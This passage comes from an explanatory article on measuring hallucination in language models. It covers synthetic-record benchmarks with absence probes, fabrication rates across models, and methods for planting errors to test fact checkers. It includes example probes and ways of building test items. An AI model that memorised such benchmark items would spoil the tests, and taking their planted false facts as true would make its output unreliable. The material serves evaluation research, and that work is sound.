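| Level | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L01 | A fact stated in one document | Where was Marant born? |
| L02 | A small inference from one document | How long did she work for the Trust? |
| L03 | A fact from an optional part of a document | What award did her colleague Otto Brandel receive? |
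| L04 | Several conditions within one document | Who employed Marant when she was 30? |
| L05 | Counting across documents | How many surveyors did the Trust ever employ? |
| L06 | A sum or an average | What was their average length of service? |
| L07 | A comparison | Did the Trust employ more surveyors or more clerks? |
| L08 | A complete list | Who were the Trust's surveyors? |
| L09 | Several linked facts | When did the last of them leave? |
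| L10 | A condition on time | How many surveyors did the Trust employ in 1960? |
| L11 | Recognising that an entity doesn't exist | Where was Tobias Renn born? |
| L12 | Recognising that a detail is absent | What award did Marant receive? |

About half of the questions come from the first four levels, 40 per cent from L05 to L10 and 10 per cent from the last two.

RIKER keeps its records in a relational database, so its program can compute the answers in SQL, the standard language for querying such databases. For the L10 example, the query could be:

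```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM employment
WHERE employer = 'Harrow Canal Trust'
  AND occupation = 'land surveyor'
  AND start_year <= 1960 AND end_year >= 1960
```

Marant worked there from 1955 to 1979 and so counts as one of the surveyors working there in 1960. The total need not appear in any document. To find it by reading, a model has to identify every surveyor, extract two dates for each, compare them with 1960 and keep an accurate count. A human annotator would have to do the same, and would make mistakes too.

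A program also does the marking, using one of four rules that the question specifies. Names and yes-or-no answers must match the key exactly. For numbers, the program extracts the figure from the response and tolerates differences in formatting. For lists, it compares the two sets of items, ignoring order. The fourth rule accepts equivalent forms of a structured answer if they are known in advance. For this to work, each question also specifies the reply format, such as only a number or a last line that starts "Final answer:". The same response therefore always gets the same mark, which isn't true when people or other models do the marking.

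Roig reports accuracy on L01 to L04 as "grounding" and the error rate on L11 and L12 as "fabrication". He leaves L05 to L10 out of both. If a model counts 14 surveyors instead of 15, it may have missed a document, misread a date or added up wrongly, and he doesn't want to call all of these hallucination.

### Why an answer about nobody must be fabricated

L11 and L12 are absence probes, questions about an entity or attribute that the evaluator knows to be missing. For L11, RIKER's program takes unused names from the same pool as the names in the documents. "Tobias Renn" therefore sounds like the name of someone at the Trust, but it appears in no record or document. The only correct reply is "unknown" or an equivalent.

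Suppose a model replies that Renn was born in Dorvik. The program made every document from the records, and the records contain no Renn, so no passage about his birthplace exists. The answer is therefore a fabrication, whether the model invented the town or took it from Marant's obituary. With an ordinary question, an evaluator would first have to rule out that the model had misread the right passage, or that a second passage missing from the answer key supported the answer.

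L12 is a little less clear-cut because the person or lease does exist. If Marant's obituary mentioned a certificate for long service, a model might reasonably call that an award, and its answer would count as wrong under the key. Whoever writes the templates has to keep such near misses out of the text. L12 is also hard to separate from L03, because an optional section may be missing there too, and the right answer is then "not applicable".

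The fabrication rate counts every response that the program doesn't accept as "unknown", including garbled or unfinished ones. Roig found that probes seldom led to the endless repetition that cuts responses short, so this probably matters little for the stronger models. The rate also means little without the grounding score, because a model could pass every probe by replying "unknown" to everything. Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest model in the study, had a fabrication rate of 45.5 per cent at the shortest length, which looks better than the 68.2 per cent of Qwen3-Coder-30B. But Llama answered only 4.5 per cent of the single-document questions correctly, while Qwen answered 79.3 per cent correctly and is obviously more useful.

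### Eleven questions, eight times

Roig tested 33 models on documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, 24 of them on 128,000 and 11 on 200,000, always with the whole corpus in the prompt. Each model answered every question in eight runs. Qwen3-Next-80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. On the shortest corpus, it answered 91.4 per cent of single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 40.9 per cent of the probes. GLM-4.5, another Chinese open-weight model, fabricated answers to none of the probes at 32,000 tokens and to 7.9 per cent at 128,000.

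These figures look more precise than they are. The 32,000-token test has 110 questions, of which about eleven are probes. Eight runs make 88 responses, and 40.9 per cent is 36 of them. Repeating a question shows how consistently a model answers it, but not how the model would do on other questions. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between two extremes. If Qwen3-Next gave the same response to each probe in every run, the evaluator would in effect have eleven observations, and a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 18 to 68 per cent. If all 88 responses were independent, it would run from about 31 to 51 per cent.

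The same applies to GLM-4.5's perfect score. A model that fabricates on 24 per cent of such questions would still answer eleven independent ones without fabricating one time in twenty. The longer corpus did not necessarily cause the rise to 7.9 per cent, because the longer test also used different questions, and about thirty probes instead of eleven.

Qwen3-Next's results should have raised suspicion in any case. Its fabrication rate was 40.9 per cent on the shortest corpus, 9.6 per cent on the middle one and 15.2 per cent on the longest, whereas most models fabricated more as the text grew. Roig attributes the 40.9 per cent rate to the small number of probes.

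### What more probes showed

He then ran a larger test on ten of the models, with four sets of 300 questions, half of them probes, and again eight runs of each. He describes the corpus as 128,000 tokens but lists it as 32,000 in his summary of the experiments. The ten models read 2.64 billion tokens over 96,000 questions, or about 27,500 per question, which fits only the shorter corpus.

On these questions, GLM-4.5 fabricated 2.1 per cent of the time and Qwen3-Next 19.9 per cent, about half its earlier rate. Qwen3-Next's rate was fairly steady across the four sets (18.0 to 21.7 per cent). Qwen3-235B's varied most, from 11.2 to 18.5 per cent, so rates can differ by several points between sets even with 150 probes.

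In the larger test, models with higher grounding scores generally fabricated less. The rankings of the ten models on grounding and on resistance to fabrication have a rank correlation of about 0.9, and the three models with the lowest grounding scores also fabricated most. Roig's main conclusion, that grounding doesn't predict resistance to fabrication, is therefore too strong. Grounding is a poor guide only among models that all score well on it. His best example is DeepSeek-V3.1, which was second only to GLM-4.5 on grounding (95.1 against 96.7 per cent) but fabricated eight times as often (17.3 against 2.1 per cent), which is a good reason to measure both.

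Some figures in the study are also inconsistent. In the discussion, GLM-4.6's overall accuracy falls from 70.9 to 26.6 per cent between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, but in the results it falls from 81.4 to 34.3 per cent. Accuracy collapses in both versions, so the conclusion stands, but the results section is the better source for quoting figures.

The much larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models on three kinds of hardware. It also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The percentages at 32,000 tokens match what 126 probes in eight runs would produce (1.19 per cent, for example, is 12 out of 1,008), so the follow-up probably had more than ten times as many distinct probes as the first test.

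| Fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 11 probes | 0.0% | 20.5% | 40.9% |
| Larger test, four sets of 150 probes | 2.1% | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| March 2026, at each model's best setting | 1.2% | 6.4% | 7.0% |

GLM-4.5 has the lowest rate in every row, so its lead is well supported, but the claim that Qwen3-Next fabricates two times in five is not well supported. Part of the drop in the last row arises because Roig reports each model's lowest rate across all temperatures and hardware. Picking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes every model look somewhat better than it is.

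DeepSeek-V3.1 fabricated 14.4 per cent of the time on one type of server and as little as 6.4 per cent on another. Roig suspects that the difference came from the software that runs the models, because the two servers used versions about two months apart and no other model showed such a gap. An evaluator who compares two models should therefore run both on the same software, however reliable the answer key is.

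On longer corpora, the lowest fabrication rates were 3.2 per cent at 128,000 tokens (GLM-4.5) and 10.3 per cent at 200,000 (Qwen3-Next), a length GLM-4.5 can't process. GLM-4.6's rate rose from 7.0 per cent on the shortest corpus to 69.5 per cent on the longest. At 32,000 tokens the median model fabricated about a quarter of the time, and larger models didn't reliably fabricate less. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0 per cent of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5 per cent with 70 billion and 26.5 per cent with 405 billion. All these models came out before 2026, and neither study includes the leading proprietary systems, so the rates don't describe the best models now in use.

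Roig warns that setting the temperature to zero, as evaluators often do to get predictable answers, can increase fabrication for most models, but this doesn't follow from his data. He bases the warning on 48 of 90 comparisons in which a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate. He compared zero with three higher settings, so if temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate about three times in four, or in 67 or 68 of the comparisons. Zero had the lowest rate in 42, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. The evidence is better for his other warning, that at zero some models are much more likely to get stuck repeating themselves on long corpora.

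### Worlds that change

Marant's record and RIKER's leases are fixed. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, May 2026) extends the method to worlds that change while the model is observing them. The benchmark uses the reference-world definition of hallucination from the first section. For a changing world, the answer key has to include the rules of change as well as the facts.

It has three parts:

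- The gridworld part has 839 probes. A gridworld is a simple map of squares with objects, doors and hazards such as fire and rising water, and the simulator that runs it knows where everything is at each moment.
- The chess part has 350 probes about positions taken from real puzzles and then altered by random legal moves. A chess engine works out the answers.
- The terminal part has 529 probes about records of software agents at work on a Linux computer, where the model sees the commands and their output.

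In the gridworld, perceptual probes are questions about what the model can currently see, such as whether a room contains a key. Causal probes are questions about what will happen, such as which squares will still be passable after the water has risen for several more steps. GPT-5.5 with extended thinking (generating a long chain of reasoning before answering) was wrong on 0.4 per cent of the perceptual probes and 25.3 per cent of the causal ones. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking was wrong on 3.7 and 20.1 per cent, respectively.

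On the causal probes, error rates rose with extended thinking, from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and from 19.7 to 24.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both models improved on perception. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. In chess, extended thinking had the opposite effect, and GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 48.3 to 0.3 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models without extended thinking had only 256 tokens for the whole answer, too few to work through many moves.

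Because the simulator controls everything the model sees, Liu and colleagues could also add misleading information and measure its effect. Some gridworld levels contain notices that contradict what the model can observe, and the conflict policy is that observations override notices. These notices partly misled even strong models. More surprisingly, an accurate notice could also increase errors. On one causal level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0 per cent of the time when a notice board correctly stated the rules, compared with 28.4 per cent when there was no board.

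Whether all these errors are hallucinations is debatable. Seeing the whole map but miscalculating where the water will be is a mistake in reasoning, much like counting 14 surveyors instead of 15. Roig excludes such mistakes from his hallucination measures, while HalluWorld's definition includes any false claim about the reference world. GPT-5.5's 25.3 per cent and GLM-4.5's 2.1 per cent therefore measure different things and are not comparable.

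### Probes that a model wrote

In the terminal part, the answers come from a language model rather than a program. This part uses 132 recorded sessions in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked on 110 software tasks. Liu and colleagues chose a weak model so that the sessions would contain a variety of mistakes. GPT-5.4 then wrote the probes and their answers from the session text and a list of changes to the computer's files. It also rated each probe from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for answerability, meaning whether the text settles the answer unambiguously. Liu and colleagues kept the probes with an answerability of 5 and a difficulty of at least 4.

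GPT-5.4 works from a reliable list of file changes, and fixed rules mark the responses. But the filter relies on GPT-5.4's ratings of probes it wrote itself. If it misinterpreted a session, it could write a wrong answer and then rate the probe as perfectly answerable. Keeping only the difficult probes may make this worse, since a probe with a wrong answer can easily look difficult.

This matters most for the uncertainty probes, where the right response is that the text doesn't give enough evidence to answer. They resemble absence probes, but a terminal session has no complete list of the questions it leaves open, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is enough. In the gridworld, where the simulator tracks what the model has and hasn't seen, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.1 per cent of uncertainty probes. In the terminal it was wrong on 23.1 per cent of them, compared with 5.9 per cent of all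 terminal probes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to abstain is much harder in realistic settings. This is plausible because a session can run to 60,000 characters of untidy output. However, an older OpenAI model, o3, also scored exactly 23.1 per cent on these probes, which is about 24 questions. If the two models failed on the same questions, they may share a weakness, or GPT-5.4 may have marked some answerable questions as unanswerable. Someone could check by reading those 24 or so sessions.

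## Checking free text, and testing the checker with planted errors

When a question has one right answer, a program can compare a model's reply with the answer from the records. Summaries and reports have no single right wording, and two faithful biographies of Ilse Marant might choose different facts and hardly share a sentence. The evaluator therefore needs a checker, a program or model that labels each claim in a text as supported by the records or not. Checkers make mistakes too, and one way to find them is to run the checker first on texts in which the evaluator has planted errors.

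### From sentences to verdicts

Suppose a model writes this biography: "Ilse Marant was born in Dorvik on 4 May 1931. She worked for the Harrow Canal Trust, which she joined in 1957, and she had two daughters." The checker splits it into claims, links each claim to a record and a field, converts dates and names to a common form, and returns a verdict.

| Claim | Field in Marant's record | Recorded value | Verdict |
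|---|---|---|---|
| Marant was born in Dorvik | birthplace | Dorvik | supported |
| Marant was born on 4 May 1931 | date of birth | 1931-05-04 | supported |
| Marant worked for the Harrow Canal Trust | employer | Harrow Canal Trust | supported |
| Marant joined the Trust in 1957 | start of employment | 1955 | contradicted |
| Marant had two daughters | none | none | undetermined |

Under the closed-world assumption, the last claim would be false. It counts against the model either way, but a separate label lets the evaluator count invented facts apart from misread ones. *ClaimDB* (2026), a test of fact-checking against databases, uses the same three verdicts and ties them to a fixed snapshot of the database, so later updates can't change them.

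Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the splitter must replace "she" with "Marant". *CREDENCE* (2026), a splitting method, gives the example of a sentence about Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize. The program cuts the sentence in two and replaces the "He" that begins the second half with Einstein's name. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) gives a model similar rules for medical notes. Every claim needs a subject, a predicate and an object, and the model must use the note's date to turn words like "yesterday" into calendar dates.

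Language models are good at extracting claims from text. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 didn't make sense on their own, and the model had missed three others. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 passages, but correcting them hardly changed the scores.

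Splitting too finely can do more harm. *AtomCite* (2026) tested how well checkers judge whether the cited pages of a document support a claim. When a checker judged the parts of a compound claim separately, it accepted only 52 to 62 per cent of the sound claims, compared with 89 to 92 per cent when it judged each claim whole. It caught only one or two percentage points more of the wrong claims. This is probably because each extra part is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 8 per cent of sound parts, and one rejected part is enough to reject the claim, it will reject about a third of sound claims that have five parts. Records leave less choice about how finely to split, because each field holds one value.

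The next step is to link claims to fields. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) proposed training a model to extract relations from a text and then looking them up in the records. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) pointed out that this assumes every record has the same attributes and that names match word for word. On more varied tables, an extraction model had an F-score of only 35.1 per cent. Current models would probably do better, but giving every invented person the same fields avoids most of the difficulty.

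A checker can also find the right record but use the wrong field. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) had language models explain credit card recommendations that an optimisation program had computed, and list the names and numbers behind each claim. Gupta's number check accepts any figure that appears anywhere in the program's output. A check like this would accept the claim that Marant joined the Trust in 1979, because 1979 is in her record as the year she left.

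The same check rejects 2400.0 if the output has 2400.00. It counted 388 wrong numbers in 150 explanations by GPT-4o-mini, but an unknown share of these differed only in format. Converting values to a standard form before comparing them avoids this problem, so that "4 May 1931" and "May 4th, 1931" both become 1931-05-04, and "the Trust" becomes "Harrow Canal Trust". *MM-ReportBench* (2026), which checks figures in reports about tables, tolerates a difference of 1 per cent. Three models each write a database query for a figure, and the figure passes if the results of at least two queries agree with it. The 1 per cent tolerance suits sums of money, but 1 per cent of 1955 is nearly twenty years, so dates need an exact match.

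### Claim precision and coverage

Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

claim precision = supported claims / all claims

coverage = required facts stated / facts required

Three of the five claims in Marant's biography are supported, so its precision is 3/5 = 0.60. To measure coverage, the evaluator first has to decide which facts a biography should contain. Suppose these are her date of birth, birthplace, occupation, employer, and the years she joined and left. The biography states three of the six correctly, omits her occupation and the year she left, and gives the wrong year for her joining, so its coverage is 3/6 = 0.50.

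A biography that consisted only of "Ilse Marant was born in Dorvik" would have perfect precision but a coverage of 1/6, so evaluators should report both numbers. Gupta's results show why. When Gupta returned the rejected claims to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to correct them, the share of claims that passed rose from 52.1 to 54.3 per cent. The number that passed, however, fell from 7.15 to 6.67 per explanation, so readers would have received slightly less verified information. (Nearly half the claims failed mainly because they cited the wrong type of evidence, so these figures are not rates of false statements.)

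*Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) defines similar measures using sets. Each fact is a triple of entity, value and type, such as (Ilse Marant, 1955, start year). If *G* is the set of triples in the generated text, *S* the set in the records and *R* the set the text should contain, precision is |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G*| and coverage is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.

The formulas work only if *G* and *R* divide the facts in the same way, a requirement that *LongRecall* (2025) also stresses. If the splitter had returned "Marant joined the Harrow Canal Trust in 1957" as a single claim, the wrong year would have made the whole claim wrong, and the correct employer would not have counted. Precision would have fallen to 2/4 = 0.50 and coverage to 2/6 = 0.33 for the same biography.

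### How to plant an error

These scores are only as good as the checker's verdicts. To test those, the evaluator can rehearse with planted errors, whose place and kind are known. There are three common ways to plant one in the sentence "Marant joined the Harrow Canal Trust in 1955":

- Negation gives "Marant never joined the Harrow Canal Trust".
- Swapping a value or entity gives "Marant joined the Harrow Canal Trust in 1957", or names a different employer.
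- Adding an unsupported fact gives "Marant joined the Harrow Canal Trust in 1955, on the advice of an uncle".

Negating a statement plants an error only if the statement was true. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a false claim about Michael Sheen that became true when "did not" was inserted. Errors can also be planted by swapping details. The program used in *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation, replaces one person with another or one date with another. It edits words by their position in the sentence, so it can't change another occurrence by accident. *InFi-Check* (2026) includes a subtler change, in which a statement that a company forecast growth becomes a statement that it grew.

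An evaluator can also change the source instead of the text. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) does this to test checkers on answers that models write from the output of software tools. The output consists of named fields with values, much like Marant's record. A program either replaces a value with one from another output of the same kind, so that the answer contradicts its source, or deletes a field, so that the answer contains an unsupported value. For Marant, the evaluator would change 1955 to 1957 in a copy of her record and keep a biography that gives 1955. The prose stays natural, and the program can use the changed field to identify which words are now wrong.

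*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered texts, in which language models planted the errors. In the part based on Wikipedia, a program first finds the names, dates and numbers in a passage. A model then attributes something to the wrong entity, alters a number or invents a detail, at one of three levels of subtlety. An obvious change turns the Israeli music duo Red Axes into Norwegians based in Reykjavik, while a subtle one shortens a record's run from 29 weeks to 28. The model also returns each original phrase with its replacement, which gives the exact span (the stretch of text that contains the error) and its correction. Three models scored every altered text, and Qiu and colleagues kept only the texts that all three rated highly. People inspected 100 texts in each language and found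 that about 98 per cent of the individual changes were valid.

For *ReFACT*, presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, Wang, Preiß and colleagues planted errors in popular answers from r/AskScience, a Reddit forum for scientific questions. A model either negated a statement or replaced a key term, and tagged the change. In one answer, "your DNA" became "your RNA". After another model screened out synonyms, human annotators checked that each altered answer was coherent, false and correctly tagged. In a batch of 400, only 58 per cent of the negations and 57 per cent of the replacements passed.

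An evaluator who skipped this human check could badly underestimate a checker. Suppose a checker flags 90 per cent of real errors and 8 per cent of sound claims. If 42 per cent of the planted errors were in fact still true, it would flag only

0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.08 = 0.56

of them. This is a worst case, because some of the changes that annotators rejected were probably false but incoherent or badly tagged. In a sample from Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, 5 per cent of the responses that a model had rewritten to contain errors were still faithful, which would lower the measured rate from 0.90 to 0.86. With invented records, a program can avoid the problem for swaps by confirming that the new value differs from the recorded one.

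Planted errors can also be too easy to recognise. Ivanov and colleagues had a model add offers to do things that no available tool could do, and found that 99 per cent of these examples ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". A checker could have found nearly all of them without looking at the source. The team reworded the offers and put similar ones in the sound answers, with tools that could carry them out. Answers with additions were also longer than sound ones, so the team made sound versions with exactly the same words by adding the missing support to the source.

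### How well checkers found planted errors

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on HaluCheck. A model could say that a text contained an error, say that it didn't, or answer "uncertain" for half a mark. The table gives results for the English texts with altered facts. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third and excludes uncertain answers.

| Model | Score (%) | Answered "uncertain" (%) | Right when it gave a verdict (%) | F1 for finding the span (%) |
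|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 16.6 | 91.8 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 0.9 | 81.8 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 75.3 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 55.6 | 84.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 1.6 | 54.9 | 23.7 |

A model that guessed, or always answered "uncertain", would score about 50. GPT-5 Mini scored lower than GPT-5.4 but was right more often when it gave a verdict, perhaps because it declined the harder texts. All the models were much worse at identifying which words were wrong than at recognising that a text contained an error.

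*ReFACT* tested older models, the best of which, GPT-4o, judged 67 per cent of answers correctly. It located 66 per cent of the negations but only 47 per cent of the replaced terms. A prediction counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true span. About 61 per cent of the open-weight models' wrong predictions about location had nothing to do with the error, and often picked out a prominent scientific term instead.

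Neither of these tests gives the checker a source, so both measure its world knowledge, such as whether a run lasted 28 or 29 weeks. A checker with the right record only has to compare the number in the text with the number in the record, so low scores on these tests don't mean that a record-based checker will do badly.

HaluCheck's other part does supply a source. It consists of logs in which an AI agent plans a task, calls tools and reports the results, with an error planted at one step. The best scores were 72.4 per cent in English and 64.6 per cent in Chinese, where most models scored close to 50 per cent. The logs are harder to check than a short biography because they are long and an error can carry over into later steps. The planted errors were also less reliable, since human inspectors judged only 84 per cent of the changes in the Chinese logs to be valid.

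*ToolHACE* comes closer to testing a checker against records, because the checker sees both the answer and the structured output behind it. Three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6) averaged an F1 of 66 to 68 per cent for finding the erroneous spans. They did worst on values that contradicted the source, at 51 to 56 per cent, although a program that compared the right fields should catch most of these. A small model trained on examples from the same dataset reached 79 per cent. Ivanov and colleagues write that worked examples in the prompt sharply reduced the general-purpose models' scores, but their results table shows changes of two points or less.

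### Calibrating a checker

The errors a checker misses in a rehearsal often point to a faulty step. If it misses every swapped date, the step that converts dates is probably broken. If it flags "joined in 1957" but accepts "joined in 1979", it is accepting any value that appears anywhere in the record. If it flags nothing near the end of long texts, the splitter may be cutting them short. A successful rehearsal therefore shows that the pipeline runs from text to verdict, links claims to the right fields, and has no step that fails badly on the kinds of error planted.

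Planted errors that the splitter drops must count as misses. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that a labelling pipeline gave the correct label to all 729 planted errors whose spans it had picked out. That score excludes any planted errors the pipeline overlooked.

The evaluator also needs clean text, to measure false alarms. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had GPT-4 rate the faithfulness of texts from the travel company Expedia. GPT-4 gave the lowest rating to 6.8 per cent of 1,393 sentences that they regarded as faithful. This happened mainly because a single summary sentence leaves out much of the source, which makes it incomplete but not wrong.

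Suppose a rehearsal contains 100 planted errors and 100 clean claims, and the checker flags 90 of the errors and 8 of the clean claims. Its sensitivity *s*, the share of wrong claims it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity *c*, the share of sound claims it lets pass, is 0.92. If a share *h* of the claims in a new text is wrong, the checker should flag

*h*·*s* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)

of all claims. The first term is the wrong claims it catches and the second is its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same relationship to language models that act as judges.

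| True error rate *h* | Wrong claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Expected flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 49.0% |

The checker flags 8 per cent of claims even in a text with no errors. If 5 per cent of the claims are wrong, nearly two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, so an evaluator shouldn't report the flag rate as the error rate. Solving the formula for *h* gives a corrected estimate, but only if *s* and *c* also hold for the errors that models make naturally, and a rehearsal with planted errors doesn't show whether they do.

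Both rates are uncertain. With 100 claims of each kind, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.83 to 0.94 for sensitivity and about 4 to 15 per cent for the false-alarm rate. At a true error rate of 5 per cent, the expected flag rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 19 per cent. Most of this range comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, because 95 per cent of the claims are sound. When errors are rare, adding clean claims to the rehearsal is therefore more useful than adding planted errors. With 1,000 clean claims and 80 false alarms, the interval for the false-alarm rate would narrow to about 6 to 10 per cent. A program can also produce clean claims easily by filling in templates from the records.

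The rates must refer to the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for customer-service conversations, combines a sensitivity for patterns of error with a flag rate for single turns, and warns that the result is only an order-of-magnitude illustration. Rates for different units can differ greatly. A checker that passes 92 per cent of sound claims will pass a faultless summary of ten claims only 43 per cent of the time (0.92^10) if its mistakes are independent. An evaluator counting flagged summaries should therefore measure both rates on whole summaries.

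## When the answer key gives the wrong verdict

An answer key made from invented records is reliable for the questions its author foresaw. A model that writes freely about Ilse Marant will eventually make a statement the author didn't foresee, and the key still has to return a verdict. A verdict that differs from the one the evaluator intended is an oracle mismatch. For Liu and colleagues, HalluWorld's main advantage is that its labels can come from the simulator's state instead of from people annotating the output afterwards. This works for the probes they designed around the simulator, but it wouldn't work for every sentence a model could write about the same world.

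Software testers accepted this limit long ago. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recounts Doug Hoffman's 1998 argument that nobody can specify everything relevant about a system before and after a test. A program that takes ten hours to add 2 and 2 passes a test that only compares its answer with 4. A network printer fails a test that expects a page within a minute, even if it is correctly finishing someone else's long document first. Barr and colleagues accordingly define an oracle as a partial function, which means it may have no verdict for some behaviour. An answer key can give the wrong verdict when it treats whatever it doesn't cover as false.

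### Five statements about Ilse Marant

Suppose a naive key searches for the field that a statement seems to be about and compares its value with the one in the statement. If it finds no such field, it applies the closed-world assumption and returns "false".

| Statement | Naive key | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She worked at the Trust for 24 years | false (no field for length of service) | true (1979 − 1955 = 24) |
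| She was born in spring | false (no field for season) | undetermined until the author places Dorvik in a hemisphere |
| She never won a prize | true (awards: none) | true only if the field covers every kind of prize |
| She was a public servant | false (occupation: land surveyor) | undetermined |
| She was born in Dorvik, a port town | true (birthplace: Dorvik) | unsupported, because the record doesn't describe the town |

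Marant's record gives only the years 1955 and 1979, so a rule that subtracts them to get 24 years of service needs some tolerance. Marant could have served anywhere from just over 23 years (December 1955 to January 1979) to nearly 25 (January 1955 to December 1979), and the author has to decide which answers to accept.

Marant's birthday, 4 May, falls in spring in the northern hemisphere and in autumn in the southern. Most readers would assume the north without noticing, but Dorvik is invented and the record doesn't give its location. The verdict on prizes may well be right, but only if the author meant the "awards" field to list every prize. If it covers only professional honours, Marant could have won a prize at school.

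Neither the public servant nor the port appears in the record, but an evaluator should treat them differently. Calling Marant a public servant is an interpretation of a recorded fact, and its accuracy depends on whether the Trust was a public body, a charity or a company. The port is a fabrication with no basis in the record, though the name may have suggested it, since *vik* means "bay" in Scandinavian languages. The naive key rejects the interpretation and accepts the fabrication because it checks nothing after matching "Dorvik".

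### Where the mismatches come from

The statement about 24 years fails because the key lacks an inference rule. The statements about the season and public service fail because the fields are too coarse. Adding a hemisphere for the town and a legal form for the Trust would settle both, but no author can add a field for everything a model might mention. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, sorted 159 ambiguous examples from fact-checking benchmarks by their main cause. In 38 per cent, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement had a full name. In 30 per cent, the wording had several reasonable meanings. In 10 per cent, the verdict depended on precision, such as whether "1000" is a fair report of 1000.3.

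A verdict can also be wrong because a right answer can have several valid wordings. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the question "What is the Australian dollar called?" with the recorded answer "AUD". A scorer that requires an exact match would reject "Australian dollar". *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examines tests that ask for short answers to questions about images. On one test, 47.7 per cent of the InternVL3 model's answers that were marked wrong were acceptable. This figure is an estimate, because another model judged which answers were acceptable, using only the text.

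Real places and institutions cause trouble because they bring in outside knowledge. If Marant's invented birthplace were Rotterdam, "a port town" would be true but missing from the record. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a model treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same football club, which is correct for Manchester United, but a human annotator who didn't know the nickname might disagree. A model may also use outside knowledge instead of the invented facts. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no address, which is true of the real world but contradicts the document.

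An invented name can also lead to a wrong verdict if it matches a real person. Zhang and colleagues cite the question "What does George Wilson do for a living?", which could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a character in the comic strip *Dennis the Menace* or one of several athletes. An author who happened to pick that name for an absence probe would expect "unknown" and would record a fabrication if the model correctly described one of the athletes.

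If there is no stated policy for conflicts between documents, the key may also reject a defensible answer when they disagree, as the newspaper notice and the staff register do about when Marant joined the Trust. Questions whose answers change over time create the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found a question about who is president of Peru "now" with Ollanta Humala as the answer, although his term ended in 2016. If the documents about the Trust span several decades, their author should therefore ask who ran it in a particular year.

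Finally, a key may count a claim as false because it is absent from the record. Valjakka and colleagues compare two criteria that differ on this point, faithfulness and the less strict factual correctness. Their human annotators judged 499 of 900 answers to be free of hallucination. GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of those 499 (76 per cent) when its instructions were based on faithfulness, and 76 (15 per cent) when they were based on factual correctness. With the factual correctness instructions, it also missed more of the 401 real hallucinations (47 instead of 4).

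Valjakka and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the extra details from answers and having the shortened answers relabelled under the stricter instructions. The share of sound answers rejected fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent, so the extra details explain more than half of the false alarms. An evaluator who invents the records can still count anything missing from them as false, as long as the models are told about this rule.

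### When most of the flags are the key's own errors

When few of a model's claims are wrong, a key that rejects even a small share of the sound ones can more than double the measured error rate. Suppose a model writes 10,000 claims, of which 3 per cent are wrong. The key flags all 300 wrong claims, but it also flags 4 per cent of the 9,700 sound ones, or 388, for a total of 688. The measured error rate is then 6.9 per cent, and 56 per cent of the flags are mistaken.

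The table applies the flag-rate formula from the previous section to the same key and to models of different quality.

| True error rate | Measured error rate | Share of flags that are the key's errors |
|---|---|---|
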